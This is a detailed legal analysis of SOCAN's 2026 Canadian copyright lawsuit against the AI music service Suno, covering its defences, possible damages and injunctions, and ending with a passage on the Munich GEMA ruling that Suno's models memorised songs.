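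A plaintiff can rebut that presumption by showing a certain relationship or degree of control between the company and the people who infringed. A court may also infer authorization from sufficient indifference. The library won on its photocopiers because there was no evidence that patrons had used them illegally, and because it did not control what they copied or why.

Suno can argue that most of its users want birthday songs and other new music, and that it permits only lawful use. Its terms limit free users to "lawful, internal, personal and non-commercial purposes". According to Neon Music, the terms also require users to cover claims against Suno that arise from generating or using outputs. Suno may be able to use that requirement to recover money from a user, but SOCAN can still sue Suno.

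SOCAN answers that Suno encourages infringement or is indifferent to it, and hides behind its terms. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar point in *CCH*, where a notice above a library's photocopiers warned that some copying might infringe copyright and said the library was not responsible for infringing copies. The Federal Court of Appeal had treated the notice as an acknowledgement that patrons would break the law, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Suno can therefore argue that its terms are a sensible warning and do not show that it expected users to infringe.

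But a warning notice would probably not have protected a library from liability if it could control what its patrons copied. Suno can refuse a prompt, block an upload, remove a track or close an account. Its software also processes the lyrics and audio that users enter. This control is SOCAN's best reply to the photocopier comparison, and it makes the terms of use a much weaker defence than they first appear.

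SOCAN's argument that Suno added guardrails late is less convincing as proof that Suno knew its business was infringing. If posting a warning notice is not an admission of infringement, adding a filter should not be one either. Otherwise, companies would have a reason not to add safeguards, because each one would become evidence against them.

The guardrails are better evidence of control. If Suno can screen lyrics now, SOCAN will ask why it could not do so when it launched in Canada. Suno might answer that the tools did not exist, that it had not yet found suitable suppliers or that it had other safeguards. Once the filters were working, they were evidence that Suno was not indifferent, even if they missed some songs, so the date of each track matters here too.

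What Suno knew about particular tracks also matters. In *SOCAN v. CAIP* (2004), the dispute with internet providers, the Supreme Court of Canada said that a company does not necessarily authorize infringement by knowing that people might misuse neutral technology. A company that is notified of specific infringing material and leaves it online may, in some circumstances, authorize the infringement. The court warned against drawing that conclusion too quickly, since an internet company may be unable to judge whether a complaint is right.

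SOCAN has not said publicly whether it identified individual tracks to Suno before suing, but it identifies 150 in its statement of claim. If Suno left those tracks online after receiving the claim, it would find it harder to deny that it was indifferent from then on, at least about the obvious copies.

### What *Voltage* adds

Suno can also draw on the Federal Court of Appeal's ruling in *Voltage*. The court quoted a textbook passage under which an authorizer must "grant or purport to grant" the right to do the disputed act. Under that passage, someone who enables, assists or even encourages an infringement does not authorize it unless they claim some authority to permit it. SOCAN's allegation that Suno encourages infringement may therefore not be enough by itself to prove authorization.

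The passage is hard to reconcile with *CCH*, which includes "encourage" in its definition of authorization. SOCAN can also point out that Suno gives paying subscribers commercial rights to their tracks, which sounds like permission to stream and sell them. Suno would answer that it transfers only the rights it owns and does not claim to license Joni Mitchell's song. That is a good point about the wording of the assignment, but Suno's advertising and the instructions users see could give a different impression.

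*Voltage* also rejected one form of indirect authorization. The film company argued that subscribers were liable because they let others use their internet connections to share a film. The court replied that someone who posts a film for download is already authorizing others to copy it. Torys' *Authorizing copyright infringement in the digital age* (2023) explains that an authorizer permits the copying itself, rather than merely permitting someone else to authorize it.

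That reasoning would help Suno with tracks that its users offer for download. But a user who posts a track for streaming is performing the song, and SOCAN alleges that Suno permits that performance. Only one step separates Suno's permission from the infringing act, so *Voltage* probably does not rule out SOCAN's argument. Suno is also more involved in the infringement than the internet subscribers were, because its own system generates and stores the track.

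Suno's control of the evidence could work against it. The Federal Court of Appeal explained that when a defendant alone holds key evidence, a judge may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming the missing evidence would have hurt the defendant. The judge does not have to do so, and the film company's failure to seek evidence from the subscribers counted against it. SOCAN should therefore ask for the prompts and uploads behind the 150 tracks before asking the court to draw this inference. If Suno blames a user's upload but cannot produce a record of it, its defence will look much weaker.

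The argument that users are responsible is strongest for uploaded songs that users publish or send elsewhere themselves, and weakest for tracks whose tunes came from Suno's model and that Suno streams from its own public pages.

### Does Suno only host the tracks?

Suno could also argue that it only stores music for its users. Section 31.1 of the Copyright Act protects several kinds of internet service. Parliament added it in 2012 as part of amendments meant partly to "clarify Internet service providers' liability", according to the official summary that the Federal Court of Appeal quotes in *Voltage*.

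The most relevant part is section 31.1(4). A company that provides digital storage in which "another person" stores a work so that people can receive it over the internet does not infringe copyright "by virtue of that act alone". The company loses this protection for a particular work if it knows of a court decision that the person who stored the work infringed copyright.

Suppose a band uploads an unlicensed cover to a website that hosts recordings. The website is storing music that the band supplied, and Canadian law does not generally require it to remove the cover when a copyright owner complains. Under the system Parliament chose, known as notice and notice, the website forwards the complaint to the user. Suno might rely on that choice to argue that leaving a disputed track online does not make it an infringer.

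SOCAN would reply that Suno's system processes the prompt, generates the audio and creates the file before its servers store it. Even if the user asks for the track, it is hard to describe the user as the only person who stored it. The words "by virtue of that act alone" also mean that section 31.1 does not excuse Suno's other acts, such as supplying the melody or promoting the track.

The hosting rule fits a user's original upload better than it fits the generated track. If someone uploads a demo and Suno only keeps the file, Suno is storing another person's material, but once its model turns the demo into a new performance, Suno has changed what listeners will hear. When a user posts a Suno track on another music platform, the hosting rule may protect that platform, but that wouldn't help Suno.

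Suno has a related argument under section 2.4(1)(b), which covers anyone who only provides the means for somebody else's communication. In *SOCAN v. CAIP*, the Supreme Court applied this rule to internet companies that acted as neutral carriers of other people's content. They did not choose or change the music, and their equipment worked the same way whatever customers sent.

Hosting looks like one of Suno's weaker defences for tracks it generated. Its servers may be neutral when they send a finished file to a listener, but the court is likely to consider the whole service, and a model that writes and performs the music is far from a neutral carrier. Suno would have a better argument if it offered storage and music generation separately rather than together.

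### The rule against enabling infringement

Even a genuine hosting company loses the protection of section 31.1 if it infringes under section 27(2.3). That provision, also from 2012, makes it an infringement to provide an online service "primarily for the purpose of enabling acts of copyright infringement" if someone actually infringes copyright online by using it.

Parliament aimed section 27(2.3) at services for pirating music and films, and the word "primarily" gives Suno a strong answer. A piracy website has little purpose besides infringement, whereas Suno can point to millions of new songs that infringe nobody's copyright. This may be why SOCAN's public statements about the lawsuit do not cite the section.

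The Act lists factors that a court may consider, including how the company promoted the service, whether it knew of a significant number of infringements, whether the service has other significant uses, what the company could do and did do to limit infringement, how it benefited, and whether it could survive financially without the infringement.

SOCAN could point to Suno's ability to filter prompts and its subscription income. Suno would answer that its service has a variety of lawful uses and can evidently attract customers who do not want copies of famous songs. The point about financial survival concerns infringing *uses* of the service. SOCAN could argue that Suno would never have had a business without training on unlicensed music, but that would not show that customers pay mainly to infringe.

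On the public evidence, section 27(2.3) seems unlikely to apply to Suno. That would not help Suno much against the rest of the claim, since a service with an overwhelmingly lawful purpose can still infringe directly when it streams a particular track.

### Would fair dealing excuse the copying?

Fair dealing allows people to use a protected work without permission if the use is fair and is for a purpose listed in the Copyright Act. The purposes are research, private study, education, parody, satire, criticism, review and news reporting. The defendant has to prove both that the use is for a listed purpose and that it is fair.

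American fair use has no closed list of purposes. In Massachusetts, Suno relies on it to defend its training, which it calls "a back-end technological process, invisible to the public". In making that argument, Suno assumes that the final product does not infringe. Even if Canada had the same exception, the argument would be of little use against SOCAN, which is suing over the final product.

Canadian courts have interpreted the listed purposes generously. In *SOCAN v. Bell Canada* (2012), SOCAN wanted royalties for the 30- to 90-second previews that online music stores offered. The Supreme Court held that customers used the previews for research, because listening helped them decide what to buy. The court repeated that fair dealing "must not be interpreted restrictively" (quoted in Sookman 2026, *ALAI Copyright*).

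The court considered the customers' purpose, even though the stores' own purpose was to sell music. This could help Suno, because a user may have a listed purpose even when Suno is trying to make money. A student might generate several arrangements of "Both Sides Now" to study its harmony. A teacher might use one in a lesson, and a comedian might put new words to the tune. But most visitors to a public music page are probably there for entertainment, which is not a listed purpose.

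If Suno could show that its copying served a listed purpose, the court would turn to the six fairness factors from *CCH*. A complete copy of "Both Sides Now" would be much harder to defend as fair than the 2012 previews were.

| Factor | The music-store previews | A complete Suno version of "Both Sides Now" |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Helping customers choose music | Depends on the user; often entertainment |
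| Character | Temporary streams | Repeated public streams, sometimes with downloads |
| Amount | A short excerpt | All or nearly all of the composition |
| Alternatives | No equally good way to sample a song before buying it | An original song, a licence or, for study, the existing recordings |
| Nature of the work | Published music, which the public benefits from hearing | The same |
| Effect on the work | Likely to encourage sales | Could replace a stream of an existing version |

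No single factor is decisive. Suno could argue that one AI-generated track barely reduces the income from a song as famous as "Both Sides Now", and that SOCAN has no evidence of lost plays. But the previews were fair largely because they were short and helped sell the complete song, unlike a free copy of the whole song.

Suno has more scope to argue parody. In *United Airlines v. Cooperstock* (2017), the Federal Court described a parody as something that evokes an existing work while differing noticeably from it, and that expresses humour or mockery. A Suno track that uses the tune of "Life is a Highway" to make fun of the song might qualify. Suno would still have to show that the copying was fair. In *Cooperstock*, the court accepted that an angry passenger's imitation of the airline's website was parody but found the copying unfair.

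Judging by the published descriptions, none of SOCAN's three best-known examples looks like a parody. Translating some of "Sk8er Boi" into Korean and changing its style does not in itself make fun of the song. Suno may find a few parodies among the 150 tracks, but fair dealing is unlikely to excuse a large collection of straightforward copies.

### The exception for user-generated content

Another possible defence is section 29.21, which Parliament added in 2012. It protects some non-commercial works that individuals make from existing material. The usual example is a home video that a parent posts online with a famous song in the background. There is little case law on how far the exception extends.

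Suno cannot use the exception in the same way as the parent, because it covers an individual who creates a new work. But it might help Suno indirectly. If the individual is entitled to post the work, then posting it is not an infringement that Suno could be liable for authorizing. The section also lets the individual authorize an intermediary to distribute the work, and it defines an intermediary broadly enough to cover a company that provides a public music page. It is less clear whether this protects the company when it streams the work for its own profit.

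Suno would struggle most with the condition that the individual create a new work in which copyright exists. Under *CCH*, a mere copy does not qualify, so it would be hard to show that a track "virtually identical" to "Both Sides Now" meets this condition, even if a human singer had made it.

AI adds a further problem, because it is uncertain how much of an output the user has created. Suno states on its website, in a passage Hathout quotes, that writing a prompt "does not constitute the creation of the song". The statement concerns American law, and Suno adds on the same page that some copyright offices may recognise a user who wrote the lyrics as the song's writer. SOCAN could still quote the statement in court if Suno argued that a short prompt had made the user an author. A user who wrote new words to an old melody would have a better claim to have created something.

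The use must also be solely non-commercial. Suno's terms limit free users to non-commercial use, which helps its defence, but allow paying subscribers to earn money from their tracks. Paying for a tool does not by itself make a family video or song commercial, but a subscriber who put a track on Spotify to collect royalties would fall outside the exception.

The individual must name the source, and its author if the source names one, when that is reasonable. The title "Sk8er Boi (K-pop remix) (Avril Lavigne cover)" may partly meet this condition. The individual must also have had reasonable grounds to believe that the source material did not infringe copyright. Someone who used an official recording could probably show this, unlike someone who used an obviously pirated file.

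Finally, the new work must not have a substantial adverse effect on the market for the original, including by acting as a substitute for it. SOCAN says Suno's outputs are substitutes, though it would need evidence for particular songs. Suno could reply that nobody chooses a fan's Korean version instead of Lavigne's recording. But the relevant work is the composition, so SOCAN could also point to lost income from licensed covers and translations.

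This exception might cover an amateur who adds substantial new material to a song and shares the result for fun. It is a poor defence for close copies, and Suno would probably have to show that each track meets the conditions.

### Does SOCAN own the right in every song?

Suno can require SOCAN to prove that it holds the performing right in each of the 137 songs. According to Sookman's summary of recent rulings, a plaintiff has standing to sue only if it owns the copyright or has acquired an interest in it through a written assignment or grant. If a defendant disputes ownership, under the Act the author is presumed to own the copyright unless someone proves otherwise. SOCAN can use this presumption to establish the songwriter's ownership, but it still needs documents showing that the performing right passed from the songwriter to SOCAN.

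If a Canadian member wrote a song alone, one agreement may be enough to show that SOCAN holds the rights. A foreign song may require both the writer's agreement with a society abroad and that society's agreement with SOCAN. If three people wrote a song, SOCAN may need documents for three shares. A writer who composed the music as an employee may never have owned the copyright, because an employer is generally the first owner of copyright in work made in the course of employment.

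Such details can affect part of a lawsuit. In the Federal Court case *Matsumoto v. Canuck Eats* (2025), two photographers sued over images from food blogs. One swore that he owned eleven of them, but his blog stated that the business owned the copyright. The judge refused to grant judgment for infringement of those eleven and considered the infringement claim only for the other two.

Suno could remove individual songs from the case in the same way, but only if it found real gaps in the paperwork. Courts also try to keep such disputes manageable. Mondaq's *The devil is in the details* describes a lawsuit by Sony Music Canada over almost 100 recordings, in which the defendants demanded the name of every performer. The court held that the demand was disproportionate and that the defendants did not need to know who played the drums on each recording to prepare a defence.

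SOCAN could also have trouble expanding its list of songs. The Federal Court requires a copyright claim to include a closed list of works, name their authors, explain how the plaintiff came to own the rights and describe how the defendant copied each work. SOCAN has listed 137 songs. It would have to amend the claim to add more, because it cannot rely on a general statement that its repertoire contains many others.

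Disputes over who owns the copyrights may reduce the number of songs in the case, but they are unlikely to end it. SOCAN collects royalties under these agreements every day, and Suno would have to find a problem with all 137 songs to avoid liability altogether.

### Licences, delay and misuse

Suno could argue that its licensing agreements with Warner and BMG, mentioned by Music Business Worldwide, cover some of the songs, since both companies also publish music. The terms of the agreements are mostly secret.

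SOCAN can answer that its members assign their performing rights to it exclusively, so a publisher normally cannot grant those rights to Suno. Suno's agreements with Warner and BMG might cover recordings, training or reproduction without permitting it to stream the compositions in Canada. Unless SOCAN agreed to an exception, this defence looks weak.

Suno's arguments about delay are also weak for now. A copyright owner generally has three years to sue from when it knew, or should have known, of an infringement. Because SOCAN sued on 2 September 2026, acts on or after 2 September 2023 fall within three years even if SOCAN knew about them immediately. Suno admits that it launched a test version in July 2023, but SOCAN's chief legal officer dates the Canadian launch to that December. At most, Suno might exclude from the claim a few early tracks that Canadians could hear during the test period.

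The time limit could matter more if SOCAN amends its claim to add songs in 2027 or later. Suno might then object to claims over streams from more than three years before the amendment. SOCAN could reply that it had no reasonable way to find a particular track among millions before searching for it. Each later stream could also be a new infringement with its own time limit, so Suno could lose on recent streams even if SOCAN was too late to claim for older ones.

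In its American filing, Suno separately argues that the record companies misused their copyrights by acting anticompetitively. It might make a similar accusation against SOCAN, which controls the performing right in most of the music that Canadian businesses play. But market power alone would not show misuse, and the Copyright Board already regulates much of SOCAN's licensing.

Canadian courts also expect a party alleging copyright misuse to give details. In *Bell Canada v. Millennium Funding* (2025), Bell accused film companies of misusing copyright through mass notices to alleged infringers. The Federal Court found that Bell had not explained clearly enough what the misuse was or how it violated the policy of the Copyright Act, and the Federal Court of Appeal rejected Bell's argument that this standard was too demanding. Suno would need specific facts about SOCAN's conduct, and it has not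 given any in its public statements about the Canadian case.

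## What could the Federal Court order Suno to do or pay?

SOCAN is asking the Federal Court for damages and Suno's profits from the alleged infringement, in an amount to be set at trial, Music Business Worldwide reports. As an alternative to both, it seeks statutory damages of C$20,000 a song, which the Copyright Act allows without proof of the owner's loss or the infringer's profits. SOCAN also wants C$10 million in punitive damages, a permanent injunction against infringing the songs named in the claim, and a "wide injunction" covering every song it represents now or in future.

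The sums are small relative to Suno's revenue, and SOCAN may not be entitled to C$20,000 a song. The injunctions could affect Suno's business much more.

### Damages and profits

Under section 35 of the Act, an infringer owes damages for the copyright owner's loss, plus whatever part of the infringer's profits from the infringement the court considers just. The court excludes any profits already counted in the damages.

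The simplest measure of SOCAN's loss is the licence fee Suno should have paid, but the two never agreed on one. The Federal Court's *Yelda Haber ve Görsel Yayincilik A.S. v. GLWiZ Inc* (2025) shows how hard such a fee can be to estimate. A Turkish broadcaster sued a Canadian streaming service, GLWiZ, over 2,974 episodes of its television series and a live channel. GLWiZ admitted liability shortly before trial, so Justice Aylen decided only the remedies. The broadcaster's witnesses said they would have charged at least US$10,000 an episode for worldwide rights. But the broadcaster had never sold such a licence, and the judge could not measure the lost fees with any confidence. SOCAN has better evidence because it regularly licenses streaming services, although those services mainly stream existing songs and Suno mainly streams new ones.

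To claim profits, SOCAN has to prove only the revenue Suno earned from the infringement. Suno then has to prove every cost it wants to deduct. SOCAN's main difficulty is connecting revenue to the infringement, since most of Suno's outputs probably copy nothing.

GLWiZ earned about C$7.5 million from its whole catalogue over three years. If that revenue is split in proportion to viewing hours, the broadcaster's programmes and channel accounted for at most C$65,000, or less than 1%. The broadcaster objected to splitting the revenue this way, but it had formally admitted the C$65,000 figure before trial and could not suggest a better method, so Justice Aylen used that figure when she set statutory damages.

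A similar calculation for Suno produces tiny sums. Suno's annual revenue of about C$415 million, spread over seven million outputs a day, comes to roughly 16 cents an output, or C$24 for all 150 tracks. Dividing revenue by plays would be fairer, because a popular track is worth more than an unplayed one. If the 150 tracks accounted for one in every 100,000 plays, their share of a year's revenue would be C$4,150. Deducting Suno's costs or excluding listeners outside Canada could reduce that amount further.

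SOCAN could object that people pay Suno to generate songs, not to listen to them, so plays are a poor measure of what earns Suno's revenue. It might argue that the ability to recreate famous songs attracted subscribers. Suno's market research could support that, as could records of users subscribing soon after making such tracks. SOCAN would have more trouble arguing that Suno's training on its repertoire entitles it to a share of all Suno's revenue, because the infringement in this lawsuit is the streaming of particular tracks.

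Canadian courts sometimes award substantial profits. Smart & Biggar's *Top five 2025 trends in Canadian copyright law* describes a Quebec case in which a repeat infringer had to pay C$412,087 in damages and C$1,470,387 in profits.

If a song's copyright was not registered, Suno could avoid paying for it by proving that it did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that the song was under copyright. Section 39 would then limit the owner to an injunction. Suno would struggle to prove that it had no reason to suspect copyright in a song as well known as "Sk8er Boi".

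### What C$20,000 a song adds up to

A copyright owner can choose statutory damages at any time before final judgment, so SOCAN could examine Suno's records before deciding. For commercial infringement, the ordinary range is C$500 to C$20,000 per work. One award covers every infringement of that work in the lawsuit, regardless of how many tracks copied it or how many people listened. SOCAN's maximum is therefore C$2.74 million, based on 137 songs rather than 150 outputs.

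The total grows with each song that SOCAN adds to the claim and proves Suno infringed. The table includes C$2,000 a song because Justice Aylen awarded that amount for each episode in *GLWiZ*.

| Songs | At the C$500 minimum | At C$2,000 | At the C$20,000 maximum | Maximum as a share of Suno's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | C$68,500 | C$274,000 | C$2.74 million | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | C$500,000 | C$2 million | C$20 million | 5% |
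| 10,000 | C$5 million | C$20 million | C$200 million | 48% |

Suno takes in C$2.74 million in about two and a half days. SOCAN would need the maximum award for about 20,750 songs to match a year of Suno's revenue.

When deciding how much of the maximum to award, judges consider the defendant's good or bad faith, how both sides behaved, and the need to deter further infringement. The broadcaster in *GLWiZ* asked for C$44.6 million. Justice Aylen thought that would be grossly disproportionate and awarded C$5.96 million. That was about 90 times what GLWiZ had earned from the material, so low revenue would not necessarily mean a low award against Suno.

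Contesting the amount can make a large difference. Another judge had awarded the same broadcaster C$10,000 an episode, for mostly the same episodes, against a company that did not oppose the request for judgment. Justice Aylen noted that nobody in that case had cross-examined the broadcaster's witnesses or argued for a lower sum.

The court can lower the award to C$200 a song if Suno proves that it did not know it was infringing and had no reasonable grounds to think so. The Federal Court explained in *GLWiZ* that a defendant who receives a complaint and carries on cannot use this rule, even if it considers the complaint baseless. According to SOCAN's account, reported by Hypebot, its talks with Suno failed. Those talks would make the reduction difficult to get, at least for infringements that came after them.

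A judge can award less than the usual minimum if the works are in "a single medium" and even the minimum would produce a grossly disproportionate total. Judges have disagreed about whether an entire online service counts as one medium. Even if it does, Suno would have little chance of a reduction for 137 songs, because the minimum total would be C$68,500, which it earns in about an hour and a half. The rule could matter if SOCAN added thousands of songs. In the Federal Court's *Telewizja Polsat S.A. v. Radiopol Inc* (2006), two broadcasters sought C$20,000 for each of 2,009 works, more than C$40 million in total, and received less than the usual minimum for each.

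### The special rule for collective societies

A more basic problem for the C$20,000 claim is that section 38.1(4) of the Act restricts statutory damages when a collective society sues over the public performance of music or its communication to the public by telecommunication. Under the current text, the society can choose statutory damages for those acts only if the Copyright Board has approved a tariff or otherwise fixed the royalties, and the defendant has not paid them. The award is then three to ten times the unpaid royalties, not a sum for each song.

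On a plain reading of the law, SOCAN cannot claim C$20,000 a song for Suno's streams, because it is a collective society suing over the communication of musical works to the public. SOCAN does not explain in its public statements how its request fits this rule.

In the Government of Canada's 2012 text, the rule began "Where the defendant has not paid applicable royalties", which left room to argue that a society could use the ordinary range when no royalties applied. The current wording appears to rule that out.

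SOCAN might argue that the restriction covers performing and communicating music but does not mention authorizing others to do so. If a court agreed, the ordinary range could apply to tracks that users performed with Suno's authorization. But societies could then escape the restriction just by alleging authorization, which Parliament probably did not intend. SOCAN could also point out that it owns the performing right by assignment, but the restriction has no exception for societies that own the rights they enforce.

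SOCAN has used the royalty multiple before. In *Society of Composers, Authors and Music Publishers of Canada v. IIC Enterprises* (2011), a Federal Court case, Cheetah's Nightclub in Kelowna, British Columbia, owed C$20,383 in licence fees. The club had ignored SOCAN's letters, calls and visits, and did not file a defence. SOCAN asked for seven times the unpaid fees. The court considered the lowest award that would serve the purpose of the law, and awarded six times the fees, or C$122,300.

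For SOCAN to recover C$2.74 million this way, Suno would have to owe C$274,000 in unpaid royalties at the highest multiple or about C$913,000 at the lowest. Royalties on Canadian streams of 150 tracks are probably far below either figure, but some tariffs charge a percentage of a service's revenue instead of a fee per song. If Suno earned C$10 million a year in Canada and owed 5% of it, both figures being hypothetical, the royalties would be C$500,000 a year and the award C$1.5 million to C$5 million for each unpaid year. SOCAN could then recover more under the special rule than it now claims for the 137 songs.

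If no tariff applies to Suno, SOCAN will probably have to rely on ordinary damages and profits for the streams.

### When courts punish an infringer

SOCAN bases its request for C$10 million in punitive damages on what it calls Suno's "wilful and knowing infringement". Canadian courts reserve punitive damages for malicious, oppressive and high-handed conduct that departs markedly from ordinary standards of decency. A judge must also find that the other awards are not enough to punish and deter the defendant. Relevant facts include whether the defendant planned the misconduct, knew it was wrong, hid it, persisted for a long time and profited from it.

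The broadcaster in *GLWiZ* sought C$500,000 in punitive damages but received none, because Justice Aylen decided that the statutory damages were punishment enough. The repeat infringer in Quebec had to pay C$50,000. SOCAN is asking for C$10 million, 200 times that amount.

SOCAN's best argument may be that the other possible awards are small. If Suno owed only a few thousand dollars in damages and profits, the judgment would hardly deter a company that earns more than C$1 million a day. SOCAN would also rely on its allegation that Suno knew from the start that it needed a licence. Suno could answer that no Canadian court had decided how the performing right applies to AI-generated music, and that a company can be wrong about an unsettled point of law without behaving outrageously. Internal messages could weaken that answer if they showed that Suno's managers believed they were infringing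 and carried on. On the public evidence, an award close to C$10 million looks unlikely.

SOCAN might not be able to claim punitive damages on top of the royalty multiple. The Act expressly preserves them for an owner who chooses the ordinary per-song range, but has no such provision for a society that chooses the multiple. The multiple replaces other monetary remedies "provided by this Act", so SOCAN could argue that punitive damages remain available because they come from judge-made law.

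If SOCAN won the maximum for 137 songs and the full C$10 million, Suno would owe C$12.74 million, about 3% of its annual revenue. SOCAN might need an American court's help to collect if Suno had few assets in Canada.

### An injunction for 137 songs or for all of them

An ordinary injunction would forbid Suno from infringing SOCAN's rights in the songs named in the lawsuit. Suno would have to remove the 150 tracks and any others that copied the same songs, including tracks SOCAN had not found.

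Completely removing access to a work can be difficult. GLWiZ tried to disable some of the Turkish programmes after a complaint, but its technical manager testified that a software fault still let users watch programmes they had saved as favourites. Similarly, a Suno track removed from the Explore page could remain available through a playlist or an old link. The Federal Court's final order required GLWiZ to delete every copy within 14 days and confirm under oath that it had done so.

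Section 39.1 of the Act allows the wide injunction. Under its current text, a court that grants an ordinary injunction can extend it to other works if the plaintiff owns the copyright in them, or holds an interest in it by licence, and shows that the defendant will probably infringe them unless the court forbids it. The order can cover works that the plaintiff acquires later or that nobody has written yet. A song that a SOCAN member writes in 2028 could therefore be protected without a new lawsuit.

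In *GLWiZ*, Justice Aylen refused to extend protection to 68 more programmes because the broadcaster had not proved that it held the rights to them. Its witnesses had described many of them as the broadcaster's programmes, but had not said that it owned the copyright or held a licence. SOCAN cannot realistically produce documents for every song in its repertoire. In the nightclub case, the Federal Court accepted evidence that SOCAN owns or administers the performing right in "virtually all popular musical works in current use", but the club was not there to challenge that evidence. Suno probably will challenge any similar evidence.

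SOCAN could cite the variety of the 137 songs it has listed, from a folk song to a French rock opera, as evidence that Suno is likely to infringe others. Suno could reply that the tracks at issue came from older models that it is retiring, and that it now screens lyrics and uploads. It could also say that its model probably hasn't memorised most little-known songs. SOCAN could answer that last point if users could still upload such songs and publish the results. The court might grant the order only for well-known songs, but it would then have to specify which ones.

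Courts have granted similarly broad orders to companies that own large catalogues. Twentieth Century Fox won one against a man who had posted hundreds of television episodes online. Mondaq's *$10.5 Million in Damages Awarded by Federal Court of Canada* reports that the injunction covered all of Fox's works, including future ones. The court awarded C$10 million in statutory damages, out of a possible C$14 million or more, according to Mondaq's *D'oh! Fox Teaches Infringer a Costly Lesson*. The lawyer McKeown describes another case in which a court protected a whole television signal, including future works, after the defendant did not object.

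The nearest example involving a collective society concerns photocopied textbooks. Access Copyright, which represents authors and publishers, won orders against a Montreal copy shop and Riaz Lari, who ran it. Maravei (2006) explains in *Higher Stakes for Copyright Infringers* that the orders covered textbooks whose copyright holders had licensed Access Copyright. The orders therefore protected a repertoire, although Maravei does not name section 39.1 as their basis.

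Lari kept copying, and in 2005 a judge found him in contempt of court for the third time. He later received a suspended six-month prison sentence with 400 hours of community service. In *Canadian Copyright Licensing Agency v. U-Compute* (2008), the Federal Court granted Access Copyright a warrant to imprison him.

Suno may not know that a new track resembles an existing song, whereas Lari could see which book was on the photocopier. Under a wide injunction, SOCAN could accuse Suno of contempt over one unnoticed copy of any song in SOCAN's repertoire, although it would have to prove contempt beyond a reasonable doubt. A judge might therefore prefer to order Suno to use particular filters and promptly remove tracks that SOCAN identified. SOCAN would probably want a complete ban, because otherwise it would have to search millions of new tracks a day.

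### How could Suno comply?

Filtering looks practical for 137 songs. Suno could compare the melody and words of each finished track with those songs before making it public.

Protecting the whole repertoire would be much harder. Suno would need usable reference copies of a huge number of songs, would have to add new ones constantly, and would have to decide how much similarity to allow. A strict filter that wrongly flagged 1% of seven million outputs a day would block 70,000 original tracks daily. Suno could reduce the burden by checking only tracks that users wanted to publish, provided the court accepted that streaming a private track to its maker did not infringe.

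Suno could instead block visitors with Canadian internet addresses. A few would get around the block with software that disguises their location, but Suno would no longer be offering them its service. Suno would lose its Canadian subscribers and still owe money for past infringements. A narrower block could cover only the public pages and let Canadians keep generating tracks for themselves.

On its litigation page, SOCAN asks that Suno "stop making infringing outputs available", which Suno could do without changing the model if its filters worked well enough. The published accounts of the claim do not mention a request to retrain or delete a model. A new model trained on licensed music could be less likely to reproduce other songs from memory, but retraining would not remove old tracks from the platform or prevent a user from uploading a recording of "Life is a Highway".

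A SOCAN licence would make the streams lawful. If it covered SOCAN's whole repertoire, it would also cover copies that Suno's filters missed, although Suno might still need permission from the owners of the reproduction rights and recordings. A wide injunction would put SOCAN in a strong position to negotiate, because without a licence Suno would have to leave Canada or rely on its filters to catch almost every copy.

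## What have courts in Germany, Denmark and the United States decided about Suno?

Munich Regional Court I is the only court known to have given a full judgment on whether Suno infringed copyright. On 31 July 2026 it ruled largely in favour of GEMA, the German collecting society, in a dispute over six songs and two of Suno's older models. A Danish case is pending. In the United States, judges have decided which claims can go ahead, but not whether Suno's training was lawful.

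GEMA's case is also the closest to SOCAN's, because both societies sue over compositions and rely on tracks that follow well-known songs. But SOCAN's 150 tracks were on Suno's public pages, while GEMA's staff and lawyers generated the tracks it took to court.

### More than a training case

GEMA filed its claim against Suno on 21 January 2025 and asked for an order against training that October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The original claim concerned the copies that GEMA said Suno's models contained and the music that Suno delivered to users in Germany. Headlines such as Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* can give the mistaken impression that GEMA sued only over training.

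The court ruled on four acts: copying the songs in the United States to train the models, keeping copies of them inside models stored in Germany, offering those models to the German public, and generating and delivering the disputed tracks. It applied American law to the training and German law to the other three.

The same chamber had ruled for GEMA against OpenAI in November 2025 over song lyrics that OpenAI's system stored and reproduced. OpenAI has appealed, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. GEMA left the lyrics out of its claim against Suno and asked the court to compare only the music.

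### Six songs and 338 prompts

For each song, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a general musical style. They gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They used versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno. It generated two tracks for each prompt, and GEMA submitted one track per song.

| Song | Style entered | Times GEMA entered the prompt | What the court heard in the track |
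|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | Same tempo and key, with an almost identical chorus melody |
| "Big in Japan" | 1980s synth pop, male voices | 124 | A verse melody that matches the original nearly note for note |
| "Daddy Cool" | 1970s disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | The same question and answer between verse and chorus, with a simpler bass riff |
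| "Forever Young" | 1980s synth pop, male voices | 12 | A verse melody that differs by one minor note |
| "Rasputin" | Late 1970s disco | 8 | The same folk-like verse and contrasting chorus, with some of the chorus melody changed |
| "Mambo No. 5", refrain only | Latino pop | 4 | The same repeated phrase over a bass that alternates between two notes |

The judges played all the songs and tracks in the courtroom on 9 March 2026. They also studied sheet music from both sides' experts but refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert. The legal test was whether an average listener could recognise creative elements of the original in the new track, and the judges counted themselves as average listeners.

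"Rasputin" was one of the harder comparisons. Part of its verse resembles a Turkish folk song, and the chorus of the Suno track sounds roughly like a lower harmony part to the original melody. The court protected the songwriters' combination of a folk-like verse with a completely new chorus, and found that combination in the Suno track, partly because the rhythm was identical. A Canadian judge would also consider the combined effect of everything copied, but might give more weight to the changed melody.

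### A copy inside the model

Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the six songs. It told the court it had obtained all of them from YouTube between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024. The court also recorded that Suno's system combined a transformer, which predicts codes in order, with a diffusion model. Suno's public documentation does not include this detail.

Suno argued that the lyrics had produced the resemblance, because the number of syllables and the natural stresses of the words shape a melody. The court accepted only that lyrics can influence which syllables fall on strong beats. It reasoned that the same words can fit a slow ballad or a fast dance tune, and that they don't determine the pitch of any note. It found the style descriptions too general to explain the resemblance either. Since the matches were long and complex, the court ruled out coincidence and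 concluded that the models had memorised the songs.

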